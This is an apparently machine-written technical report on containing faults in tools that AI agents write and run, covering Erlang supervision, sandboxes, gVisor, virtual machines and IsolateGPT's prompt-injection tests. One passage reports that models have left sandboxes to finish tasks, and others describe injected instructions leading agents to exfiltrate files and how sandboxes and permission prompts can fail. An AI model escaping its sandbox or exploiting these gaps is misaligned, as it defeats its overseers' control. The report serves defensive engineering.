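# Containing Faults in Code That AI Agents Write and Run for Themselves

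## Agents that write their own tools, and the ways code can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents can write and run a program as an action, and some save the programs that work and reuse them. Over time, such an agent builds up software that no person wrote and quite possibly no person has read. Some of that software will contain bugs, and some may be intentionally harmful.

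Engineers have long used fault-tolerant computing, which assumes that parts of a system will fail and arranges the rest to limit the damage. Three of its methods, popularized by the programming language Erlang, are to run each piece of work in an isolated process, have other processes monitor it, and restart whatever breaks. Engineers developed these methods for software that people had designed, reviewed and tested. A tool that a model wrote a minute ago has been through none of these steps, and how well the methods protect against its faults depends on how the code can fail.

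### How an agent comes to write a tool

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes an agent as having a model ψ, a context C (its prompt and memory) and a set of tools W. At each step, a policy π(· | o) uses an observation o to assign probabilities to the possible next actions, which are text and calls to any tool in W. People choose a conventional agent's tools before the task begins, but an agent that writes its own tools changes W as it works. The survey expresses such changes as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where f maps the agent system Π, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r to a new system Π′. Each tool added to W expands what the agent can do at its next step, but also adds a program that can fail.

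A model cannot run anything by itself. It depends on a software layer that Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call the "harness", which supplies tools, memory, permission checks, an execution loop and sandboxes. A sandbox restricts which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. People build the harness, but the agent writes and runs generated tools for itself. Fu and colleagues note that researchers have given such code relatively little attention.

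Agents usually make a tool when they lack one they need. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works on mathematics and science problems and first searches the tools it already has. If nothing fits, it issues a "build ticket", a short summary of the task and the missing function. A separate workflow builds the tool, so that the intermediate work of programming does not crowd the original problem out of the model's context. The model writes the function and a test script in a single pass, a sandbox runs the tests, and a second model that specialises in code reviews the outcome. If the tests fail or the review is poor, the code goes back for another attempt. Once the code passes both, the system packages it with instructions for calling it, a list of its dependencies and its test results, and registers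 the package. The agent then returns to its problem and calls the new tool.

The test script is the weak point in this arrangement. The same model writes the function and the test from the same ticket, so it can misread the task in both, and the wrong function will then pass its test. The reviewing model provides a second assessment, but nobody supplies a known correct answer. The system in *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) adds a subject-matter check to the usual syntax check and trial run, then splits large functions into small ones that it can recombine for later problems.

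The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that create a tool when their existing ones fail from systems that build up tools in advance by setting themselves exercises. Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, kept a growing library of programs for the skills it had learned. Alita (2025), a general-purpose assistant, began with very few built-in tools and wrote others as its tasks required them.

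Strong models now routinely write their own tools. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line and a file system and set them long tasks on a desktop computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one file of code in 89 of 105 tasks (84.8%), and 776 files in all. In one task, it had to find a user's 2024 medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that combined all the images into one, so that it could read them together instead of opening each separately. When the researchers told the model not to change files through commands, its average partial-credit score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. That instruction also stopped the agent from editing documents directly or keeping notes, so the loss of tools accounts for only part of the drop. Still, the drop helps explain why developers accept the risk of letting agents write their own tools.

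### One-off scripts, stored tools and long-running processes

Most generated code is short-lived. Of the 776 files that Lu and colleagues counted, only 192 (24.7%) appeared in two or more separate execution commands. The rest were scripts that the agent ran at most once. A bug in one of these scripts spoils one result, but the script may also have changed files, and those changes remain after it finishes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that direct changes to files and settings can be irreversible, and they leave automatic rollback to a saved earlier state for future work.

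An agent stores the tools it makes in a tool library, from which it can retrieve them later. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) reserves the word "tool" for a named, callable program that the agent retains across tasks. The agent can run such a program in one action without working out the procedure again, but this also means it has no occasion to notice a mistake in the procedure. A stored tool may also rely on an index or cached data that the agent built once, and these can go out of date while the code stays the same. To maintain the library, Shen and colleagues periodically merge duplicates and drop tools that agents rarely use or that often fail. Although crashes leave a trace in the usage logs, a tool that returns plausible wrong answers may look successful.

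The remaining possibility is a program, such as a server, a lengthy compilation or a script that watches a folder, that keeps running while the agent does other work. *OpenSage* (2026) describes a framework in which agents create and register tools at run time. When a call reaches its time limit, the framework moves it to the background and lets it continue. This suits slow jobs such as compiling a large codebase, but the time limit no longer separates slow tools from stuck ones, so telling them apart requires another check.

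### Faults, errors and failures

An invented example, purely as an illustration, makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A user asks an agent for the total of the invoices in a folder. The agent writes a tool that opens each file, finds the amount due and adds it to a running sum. Suppose the tool could have come out in any of four versions:

- Version A crashes when it meets an empty file.
- Version B never finishes.
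- Version C adds amounts in different currencies as if they were all the same.
- Version D gives the right total and also sends the invoice files elsewhere.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In version C, the fault is the missing currency conversion, which lies dormant while every invoice is in euros. The first invoice in dollars activates it and makes the running sum in memory wrong, which is the error. The failure occurs when the tool returns that sum to the agent. A component's failure acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. For example, the agent may copy the wrong total into a tax form.

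Failures differ in how easy they are to see. A loud failure shows up as a crash, an error message or a timeout. A quiet failure is a well-formed result that is wrong and carries no error signal. The terms come from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which produced quiet failures on purpose by letting a tool call succeed and then altering the value it returned, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent. Version A fails loudly and version C quietly. Version B, left alone, produces no output, which looks much like a program that is still working. It becomes a loud failure only if the harness imposes a deadline, as the *CUAWright* harness does by capping each command at 300 seconds in its desktop tasks.

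An empty result can also be a failure that raises no error. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test suite for agents, includes a fault in which a tool returns nothing and the agent should treat this as missing data, not as a finding that nothing exists. An invoice tool that looked in the wrong folder and reported a total of zero would fail in this way.

Faults also differ in whether they recur on a second attempt. A transient fault may vanish when the program runs again, while a deterministic fault recurs whenever the input is the same. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults in production software are transient. They arise from conditions such as a full disk, a lost signal or two operations that interfere with each other, and those conditions have changed by the time of the retry. In the error logs of one program on several dozen systems,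 he found that only one of 132 software faults recurred when a backup process repeated the operation.

That figure depends on the software's history, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for newly generated tools. Gray had in mind programs that had gone through design reviews, quality assurance, two rounds of trial release and months or years of use, which had removed most of the bugs that recur on every retry. A generated tool is a few minutes old and has perhaps been tested with a script. Version A will crash on the same empty file every time, and version C will give the same wrong total for the same folder.

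All of these categories assume that a faulty component misbehaves in some recognisable way, but a component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way at all. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* imagines generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for this inconsistency between observers.) Lamport and colleagues proved that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The remedy therefore needs several parties to compare, and an agent normally runs a single copy of its tool. It is still sensible to assume that a single generated tool might do anything, and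 so to ask what it is in a position to do.

### Containment and blast radius

Containment means limiting how far the effects of a failure or a harmful action can spread. For this, Gray relied on processes that shared no state and communicated only by messages, so one could not corrupt another's memory. The processes were also "fail-fast", meaning that each either worked correctly or detected its fault, signalled it and stopped. Making a program fail-fast is demanding, because its author has to write checks on inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Version C has no check on currencies, so it keeps running and sends its wrong total through the proper channel.

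Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. For a piece of code, the blast radius is everything the code could damage or disclose. This depends on what the code can reach, whatever its purpose. If the invoice tool runs with the user's full privileges, it could delete the user's documents or read saved passwords. In a sandbox with a read-only copy of one folder, a time limit and no network connection, about the worst it can do is return a wrong total. Versions A to D have the same blast radius when they run in the same environment, even though only one of them sends data elsewhere.

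Developers who plan by blast radius don't need to predict what will cause the harm. As Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, the model or an attacker. But the limits also make agents less useful, because the sandbox that stops version D from sending the files also stops a corrected version C from looking up today's exchange rates. Pressure to loosen the limits is strong. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

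### Buggy code and adversarial code

Version D differs from the other three because its harm is deliberate. Severity does not set it apart, since an ordinary bug can wipe a disk. Version D's total is correct, so a check on the total passes, and a restart produces the correct total again and sends the files again.

Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction among the faults that people introduce. Malicious faults are intended to cause harm, and the others are mistakes or bad decisions. Their scheme considers the aims of a human developer, but generated tools are written by a model, so this report uses a slightly broader definition. Adversarial code is code whose harmful behaviour someone or something chose, often so that it would pass the checks it will meet. A bug isn't designed around the tests, so a test folder containing an empty file will expose the one in version A. Whoever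 chooses a harmful behaviour can pick one that no test checks for, or one that stays dormant until testing ends. A hundred clean runs are therefore decent evidence against a bug that appears often, but much weaker evidence against code built to run cleanly.

Behaviour alone does not always show which sort of code one has. Suppose the model had picked a convenient text-recognition library that happens to upload each page to a company's server. The invoices would leave the machine just as they do in version D, where the disclosure is assumed to be deliberate, but nobody would have decided to disclose them.

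That choice can come from an outside attacker who never touches the code. The attacker plants instructions for the model in files, web pages or messages that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent then writes the harmful tool itself. The harm can also already be in code that the agent adopts, such as a software package or a tool that another agent shared. Anthropic observes that any external resource carries both dangers, and that the usual software precautions (fixing versions, verifying signatures, reading the source) address malicious code but not planted instructions.

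The third origin is the model's own pursuit of a goal, which needs no attacker. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company reports that its models have occasionally left a sandbox to finish a task. The definition of "adversarial" depends on selection and doesn't require malice, so it can cover an agent that was trying to help. If the model crossed a boundary because doing so served the task, the crossing was not an accident and may well happen again on a second run. Cases between accident and selection are hard to classify, because a model that uploads the invoices after weighing the user's wish for privacy could write exactly the same line of code as one that never considered it.

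## Process isolation: separating memory and separating authority

Isolation comes first among the three methods because the other two depend on it. Restarting a broken program is safe only if it has not already damaged other programs. Engineers use the word "isolation" for two different guarantees. Fault isolation stops one program from corrupting another's memory. Security isolation limits which files, network addresses and operating system functions a program may reach. Many boundaries provide fault isolation without security isolation.

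When version A of the invoice tool crashes on an empty file, fault isolation keeps the agent from crashing too. Fault isolation doesn't help with version D, which returns the right total but sends the invoices elsewhere, because version D never touches another program's memory. It opens files and a network connection in the ordinary way, using whatever authority (permission to act) it inherited from the program that started it, so only security isolation applies.

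Gray argued for processes as a way to isolate faults, and Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's creators, adopted his argument. Armstrong's *Building Highly Available Systems In Erlang* (2012) quotes Gray's requirement that a process either work correctly or detect its fault, signal it and stop. Version D does what its code was meant to do, so it has no such fault to detect.

### What Erlang processes keep apart

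An Erlang process is a very light unit of execution managed by the language's runtime. The operating system treats the runtime and all its processes as a single program. Each process has private memory, and processes cooperate by sending messages. Erlang/OTP, the official implementation, copies all the data in a message except constants and certain large blocks of binary data, which processes in the same runtime share. Erlang programs cannot change a value once it exists, so one process cannot corrupt another's data through this sharing.

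Process isolation helps considerably with buggy code. According to Erlang/OTP's *Secure Coding Guidelines*, a crashing process affects others only in ways the programmer has arranged. An endless loop does not block other processes, and terminating the looping process is enough to recover. If versions A and B of the invoice tool were written in Erlang, each would disrupt only its own process and leave the rest of the agent running.

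The same guidelines treat all loaded code as trusted. Erlang has no built-in sandbox, so any code in the runtime has unrestricted access to the system, and a malicious module can break the memory protections and crash everything. The runtime also doesn't limit resources by default, so one process can use enough memory to bring down the whole program unless the programmer has set a cap. Each runtime in a connected group has full access to all the others, even across machines. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Sandboxing untrusted code* therefore rules out isolating untrusted processes inside the runtime, and recommends a separate embedded language, such as Lua, for code that outsiders supply.

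Even the separation of memory is conditional, because the language enforces it. Ordinary Erlang code cannot write into another process's memory, but compiled C code can. This matters for generated Python tools because many Python libraries contain compiled C. According to the documentation of erlang-python, a library that runs Python inside the Erlang runtime, a C extension can crash the entire runtime, and nothing can cap the embedded code's memory or processor time. Users who need that protection have to run the Python in a separate operating-system process. Agent frameworks that borrow Erlang's design can inherit its limits. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that all agents within one process of the system share one privilege level.

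Under Erlang's rule of trusting all loaded code, a newly generated tool has as much authority as code that engineers have reviewed for months.

### From the operating-system process to the virtual machine

Isolation boundaries can be roughly ordered by strength, and the next one up from the Erlang process is the operating-system process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages these processes and controls memory, files and devices. Each process has its own address space, so the same numerical address in two processes normally refers to different physical memory. The processor checks every memory access, so the protection holds for C as well as for Python. The kernel can also limit how much memory and processor time a process uses.

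Running code in a separate process does not by itself limit the code's authority. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) points out that applications on traditional desktop systems run with the user's privileges. A Python script that an agent starts as a separate process can therefore usually read the user's documents and saved credentials and connect to any website the user can.

To do anything outside its own memory, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. The higher levels of isolation differ in which system calls they allow and which software handles them.

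In a rule-based sandbox, the host's kernel still handles the program's requests but refuses some of them. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses both. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the user's working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network traffic must go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each site's name against a list of permitted sites. The list is empty at first. Any programs the command starts are under the same limits, so a generated tool cannot escape them by launching a second script.

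File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out secret keys that it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files, even inside a writable folder, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more permissions.

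The default rules for reading are much looser. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access to them. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. It is also off by default. If the sandbox is turned on but cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless a setting tells the program to exit instead. That default would suit a convenience feature, but it is a poor choice for a security boundary because the agent keeps working after containment has failed.

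The sandboxed program and the host still share a kernel. gVisor, an open-source project for running untrusted code, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The rules reduce the number of ways to attack the kernel, but the program can still exploit a flaw in any call they permit. They also need to be tailored to each program, because rules loose enough for most programs leave most of the kernel exposed. If a program requires a broad, powerful system call, the rules have to allow it. Tailoring is harder for generated tools, because nobody knows in advance what the next one will need.

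A container gives a program its own file tree, list of processes and network configuration. The kernel keeps these separate using namespaces, which bubblewrap also uses, so the two kinds of boundary are much the same. The practical difference is that a program in a container finds none of the user's files unless someone attaches a folder. All containers on a machine share one kernel, and gVisor's documentation warns that a single vulnerability can be enough for an escape. gVisor was built to fix this weakness, so its developers have a reason to stress it.

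gVisor itself puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is a fresh implementation of Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. To the host, the Sentry is an ordinary application. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in a private table and answers without involving the host kernel at all. Other requests do require the host's help, such as reading a file that lives there. In those cases the Sentry makes its own call and never passes the program's call through, and kernel rules restrict the Sentry to a small set of calls. An attacker would therefore have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which, as gVisor points out, share no code.

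A program running in gVisor cannot use a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, and some kinds of work run more slowly. Some resources are also still shared. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the host is responsible for limiting memory and processor time and for defending against side channels, which are leaks through the physical behaviour of the hardware. Two sandboxes that use the same host file can also end up sharing the memory that holds it, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*.

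A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system. A program called a hypervisor manages it, and the processor's hardware confines it. Control returns to the host only at certain defined events. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but with heavy overhead, because each one reserves memory in advance and has to boot a full kernel. The host and the guest still share the physical processor, the hypervisor and the software that imitates disks and network cards. That software can be more complex than a system call, so gVisor's developers refuse to rank their design above or below a virtual machine in general. They argue that the ranking depends on what the host exposes.

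Climbing the ladder makes it harder for a program to break out, but doesn't change what the program may do without breaking out. Someone who takes over a program inside gVisor or a virtual machine still has whatever access the configuration allows. If a user attaches their whole home folder to a virtual machine and leaves the network open, version D can steal far more from there than from a bubblewrap sandbox that exposes one folder and no network.

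### The invoice tool at each boundary

The table below places the four versions of the invoice tool on each rung. We assume that the tool can read the invoice folder on every rung, uses only ordinary operations and has no deadline. For the rule-based sandbox, we also assume that Claude Code's sandbox is on with its default limits, and that nobody approves a new site or a run outside the sandbox.

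| Boundary | What remains shared | A: crashes | B: never finishes | C: wrong total | D: sends the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang process | The runtime, its total memory and all its privileges | Only that process ends | Other processes keep running | Agent receives it | Files leave |
| Operating-system process | Host kernel, user's files, network | Only that process ends | Other programs keep running; the kernel can cap memory and processor time | Agent receives it | Files leave |
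| Rule-based sandbox | Host kernel, most files for reading, the working folder | Only that process ends | As above | Agent receives it | Network rule stops them |
| Container | Host kernel, attached folders | Only that process ends | As above | Agent receives it | Depends on network rules |
| gVisor | Attached folders, hardware, host kernel through the Sentry | Only that process ends | As above | Agent receives it | Depends on network rules |
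| Virtual machine | Attached folders, hardware, hypervisor | Only that process ends | The machine's own allotment of memory also limits it | Agent receives it | Depends on network rules |

The lowest of the six isolation levels is enough to contain version A. None of the six stops version C, because boundaries of this kind don't check whether a number is right.

Version B stays contained everywhere, but containment doesn't stop it from running. A cap on processor time will eventually stop a loop that keeps calculating, but a program waiting for a reply that never comes uses almost no processor time. It can stay below the cap indefinitely, so only a deadline will stop it.

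Version D's column changes once network rules are added, and the stronger boundaries add no further protection against it. They protect against code that attacks the kernel, which none of the four versions does. A developer worried only about crashes and runaway loops could reasonably stop at an operating-system process with resource caps.

But bugs can also misuse authority, so security isolation is worth having even for developers who expect no attacker. Suppose a fifth version deleted the wrong folder because of a mistake in a file path. Separate memory would not prevent this, but a rule against writing outside the working folder would if the wrong folder were outside it. If the wrong folder were inside, even a virtual machine would allow the deletion unless the user had attached the working folder as read-only.

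### Isolating an agent's parts from one another

The isolation levels above concern one piece of code and its host. When an agent uses several tools, those tools also share the model's context. Two tools can run in separate processes and still influence each other if the same model reads the output of both. For example, instructions planted in an email could lead the model to fetch a document from the user's cloud storage and send it to a stranger, without any process touching another's memory.

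Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT to also separate the contexts of third-party apps attached to an assistant, such as email and cloud storage. Each app runs in its own operating-system process, called a spoke, with its own instance of the language model and its own record of past conversations. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which apps the request needs and starts their spokes.

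Spokes cannot contact one another directly. If the email spoke needs a file, it requests a file-retrieval function from the hub, which does not reveal which app will supply it. The hub returns the format that the request and reply must follow and, with the user's consent, relays both. Conventional code handles all these exchanges without a language model, so planted instructions cannot alter how they are handled. Kernel rules restrict each process's system calls, memory, processor time and file sizes, and each app can contact only its own web domain. Users can give standing permission for routine exchanges but not for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

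The IsolateGPT paper compares its system with VanillaGPT, an otherwise similar assistant without isolation, using GPT-4 in both. In each of 1,598 attacks, one app tried to take over another or steal data. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, while 7.6% of those against IsolateGPT got as far as asking the user for permission, always with a warning. The two systems did equally well on the benchmark tasks that used apps.

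Speed depended heavily on the number of apps. The overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of the 103 benchmark queries, but 42 of the 103 involved no app at all. The averages for each type of query are more informative:

| Type of query | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
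| Several apps exchanging data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Very little of the overhead comes from the process boundary. For queries with several apps, Wu and colleagues traced about 98% of the extra time to planning and retrieving memory, which the hub and each spoke now do separately. They started every spoke from scratch, and a system in regular use could avoid some of that startup work. But the test software granted all permissions automatically, so the timings leave out the seconds a person would spend reading each request.

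The design makes two assumptions that don't hold for a tool the agent has just written: that somebody has vetted the app descriptions the hub partly relies on when deciding whether to attach a warning, and that an app store has reviewed each app's functions and message formats before release. The design also does not try to prevent an attack within a single app, only to stop it from spreading.

### Three designs for three kinds of user

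IsolateGPT ultimately relies on a person to read a warning and refuse. According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, users approved about 93% of similar requests from Claude Code. Claude Code works directly on a developer's computer, and at launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network.

That figure alone does not show carelessness, because attentive users would also have approved nearly all the proposed actions if nearly all were harmless. But Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and that this fatigue set in within weeks. Someone who has approved a long run of harmless requests is less likely to notice a dangerous one. IsolateGPT's warnings are rarer and more specific, so they might hold attention better, but Wu and colleagues counted the warnings and did not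 measure how users responded.

Anthropic responded with a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, in which most commands run without a permission prompt. Prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, and a product could get the same drop just by prompting less. The sandbox justifies prompting less because an unapproved command can now do less damage, and because more of the remaining prompts concern something outside the sandbox, where a person's judgement is more useful.

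The arrangement suits developers because they need an agent that can use their own files and programs, can read shell commands, and already install software from untrusted sources several times a week. The sandbox also starts quickly. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic considers relying on these interruptions fallible too, since the user has to notice that the agent is going wrong, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

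The chat service claude.ai has a much broader audience and takes the opposite approach. Claude's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer, so the user has no risky commands to assess. The container's file system lasts for one session. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers' data separate, and most of the preparation before launch was conventional security work on networks and internal logins. This isolation also limits the agent's usefulness, because its code cannot reach the user's file system and it could keep a tool library between sessions only if something outside the container stored it.

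Claude Cowork falls between the two. It does general office work on the user's own computer, in a folder the user selects. Anthropic chose a virtual machine because a typical user cannot judge a shell command that finds and deletes files, and so can't be relied on to approve or reject it. In the original design, the guest system could reach only the selected folder and Claude's settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of its six isolation mechanisms run outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if code inside took full control of the guest.

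Anthropic's general rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's capacity for oversight. The three products also differ in what the agent needs to access, which explains at least as much of the difference in their isolation. Claude.ai is isolated so tightly because a chat service doesn't need access to the user's disk. A coding agent confined in the same way would be little use to most developers, even those who were poor at reading prompts.

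Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters in its designs held, while components it had built around them failed. In one case, data left through a permitted destination. The choice of isolation level was therefore not the designs' weakest point. Well-known isolation software has been through years of attacks that a company's new connecting code has not faced.

### When the virtual machine will not start

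Cowork's first version ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, alongside the code that the model generated. This had a security advantage because no process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from its limits. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a misleading instruction or a tired user's approval can lead it to waive them.

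The whole product was also unusable if the virtual machine could not start, and the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so the agent can now respond and help with diagnosis while the virtual machine is down. The company also moved local connectors, which are programs that link the model to other software, out of the virtual machine. There they had been harder to audit, had tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and could not work with databases on the host.

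The two senses of isolation had called for conflicting designs, because security favoured putting everything inside one boundary, while fault tolerance favoured separating the part that handles a failure from the part that fails.

According to Anthropic, the move had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to code that the agent runs. This is fair for generated tools, since a flawed or hostile one faces the same barrier as before. However, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the loop on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local connectors, and that a permission system within the application governs these actions. That system is a weaker barrier than the hypervisor if a model decides to misuse its own file access. Anthropic says this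 local arrangement now covers only existing desktop deployments, and on the Pro and Max plans only tasks that users started on the device before 6 October 2026.

Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder, a drawback that corporate customers raised when they evaluated Cowork. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, and the security software cannot inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. gVisor similarly keeps sandboxed processes out of the host's process list, although it has its own monitoring feature.

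The same opacity makes ordinary bugs harder to detect. When an Erlang process crashes, the runtime can notify any process monitoring it. But a virtual machine keeps running after a tool inside it crashes, and from the host the crashed tool can look like a busy one unless a developer has built a channel to report the crash.

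## Supervision hierarchies: who notices a failure and who decides

Isolation stops a crash from spreading, but something outside the crashed program still has to detect it and choose a response. Erlang uses a supervisor, a process whose only job is to watch other processes and act when one fails. Supervisors can also watch other supervisors, forming a tree with the processes that do the work (the workers) at the ends of the branches. A failure that one level cannot handle passes to the level above.

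*Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) explains this design, which grew out of two decades of work on telephone exchanges. These exchanges typically have less than two hours of downtime in 40 years.

### Why a failing program should not rescue itself

Armstrong assumes that every large program goes into service with errors in it, however carefully engineers have tested it. Copying the program does not help because, as Armstrong wrote to the Erlang mailing list in November 2003, both copies fail for the same reason. A second disk, by contrast, protects against the failure of the first because two disks rarely break at the same moment.

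Engineers also cannot rely on the faulty program to recover by itself. It has reached a state its author did not foresee, so it probably contains no sensible instructions for getting out. If the whole computer has failed, the program cannot run at all. Armstrong concludes that a separate process, on another machine if necessary, should detect the failure and carry out the recovery.

Armstrong's pessimism about copying probably suits a new tool better than Gray's finding that software faults rarely recurred when a backup process repeated the operation. The two seem to conflict, but the faults Gray studied were mostly transient, and a new tool's faults are probably deterministic.

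Keeping recovery separate also lets one piece of recovery code serve many workers. Armstrong recommended that a team's experts write the generic code that handles processes and errors, and that less experienced programmers write the simple sequential code that plugs into it. An agent system can divide the work the same way, with people writing and testing the supervisor once and the model writing the tools.

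### How a supervisor learns of a crash

Erlang processes can be linked in pairs. When one fails, the runtime sends the other an exit signal with the failed process's identity and the reason. By default, the receiving process terminates too, unless the reason is "normal". A group of linked processes therefore terminates together, which is useful if none of them can do useful work alone. A supervisor has to survive, so it turns on a setting that converts incoming exit signals into ordinary messages. Erlang also has a one-way version of the link, the monitor, for when only one process needs to know that the other has terminated.

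Erlang has a command that both creates a process and links to it, because a process may fail before a separate link command runs. Armstrong calls this error rare, but it would probably be more common among generated tools, since a script that needs a missing package fails almost as soon as it starts.

Exit signals can also be wrong. If the network between two machines breaks, each may receive exit signals for processes that are still running on the other. A supervisor that acts on such a signal may start a second copy of a tool while the first is still changing files.

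### "Let it crash"

Supervision affects how programmers should write workers. Under Armstrong's "let it crash" rule, code that meets a condition its specification does not cover should stop and leave recovery to another process. In his example, a function translates the machine instructions "load" and "store" into the codes 1 and 2. If the program calls it with "jump", Erlang automatically raises an exception that records what the function received, so the programmer doesn't have to add a line for unknown instructions. Armstrong complains that many programmers instead treat a gap in the specification as an opportunity for "creative guess-work".

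*Fault tolerance 101*, a set of conference slides (Armstrong, 2014), adds the instruction "Do not fail silently". A supervisor can respond only to failures that reach it, so supervision fails when a worker hides its errors. Suppose the model had written version A of the invoice tool with an error handler that skips any file it cannot read. The tool would skip the empty file without harm, but it would also skip a damaged invoice and return a total that is too low. Because the tool would still finish normally, the supervisor would not detect the failure. Erlang does not prevent a worker's author from writing such a handler.

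The rule also depends on having a specification. Armstrong defines an error as a difference between a system's behavior and its specification. He concedes that real systems often lack a complete specification, and then falls back on the intuitive idea that an error is whatever makes the program crash. Version C contains no error by that standard. It also doesn't violate any written specification, because the user asked for the total of some invoices without mentioning currencies.

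### Choosing what to restart

A supervisor has a list of its child processes that specifies how to start each one. It starts them in the listed order and stops them in reverse. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the official guide, describes three main strategies for deciding which other children to restart when one fails.

With one_for_one, the supervisor restarts only the child that failed. This suits processes that do not depend on one another, such as an invoice tool and a script that watches the downloads folder.

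With one_for_all, when one child fails, the supervisor stops all the others and then restarts them all. Suppose an agent runs a browser in one process and a script that controls it in another, and the two establish a shared session key when they start. If only one of them restarted, their keys would no longer match, so both have to restart.

With rest_for_one, the supervisor restarts the failed child and every child started after it. This suits a chain in which one process extracts text from documents, the next builds an index and the last answers searches. If the indexing process fails, the search process may still refer to an index that no longer exists, so both are restarted. The extraction process depends on neither, so it can keep running.

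All three strategies require knowing which processes depend on which. An Erlang programmer specifies these dependencies in advance. For a tool that a model has just written, either the model must declare the dependencies or the surrounding software must assume them. If the software wrongly assumes the tools are independent, the search process in the last example will keep running and answer from an index that is gone or out of date.

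Erlang's defaults are also designed for long-running services. A child is "permanent" unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so the supervisor restarts it whenever it ends, even after a success. That is right for a server but wrong for a tool that computes one answer. A permanent version D would return its total, start again and send the invoices a second time. The other two settings fit one-off tools better. The supervisor restarts a "transient" child only after an abnormal exit and never restarts a "temporary" one.

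### The restart limit

Each supervisor has a restart limit so that it doesn't keep restarting a process that always crashes. A supervisor that exceeds a set number of restarts within a set period stops all its children and then itself. Its own supervisor must then either restart it or stop as well.

A supervisor might allow at most 3 restarts in 10 seconds. If a tool crashes every 2 seconds, the supervisor restarts it at 2, 4 and 6 seconds, then gives up at 8 seconds because a fourth restart would exceed the limit. But it will keep restarting a tool that crashes every 4 seconds forever, because no 10-second period ever contains more than three restarts. By the fourth crash, at 16 seconds, the first restart is 12 seconds old and no longer counts.

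With a limit of R restarts in T seconds, a process that crashes every d seconds exhausts the limit only if R × d is less than T. The table applies this rule to the settings above and to four that Erlang/OTP discusses.

| Restarts allowed | Period | Crashes further apart than this never exhaust the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
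| 10 | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
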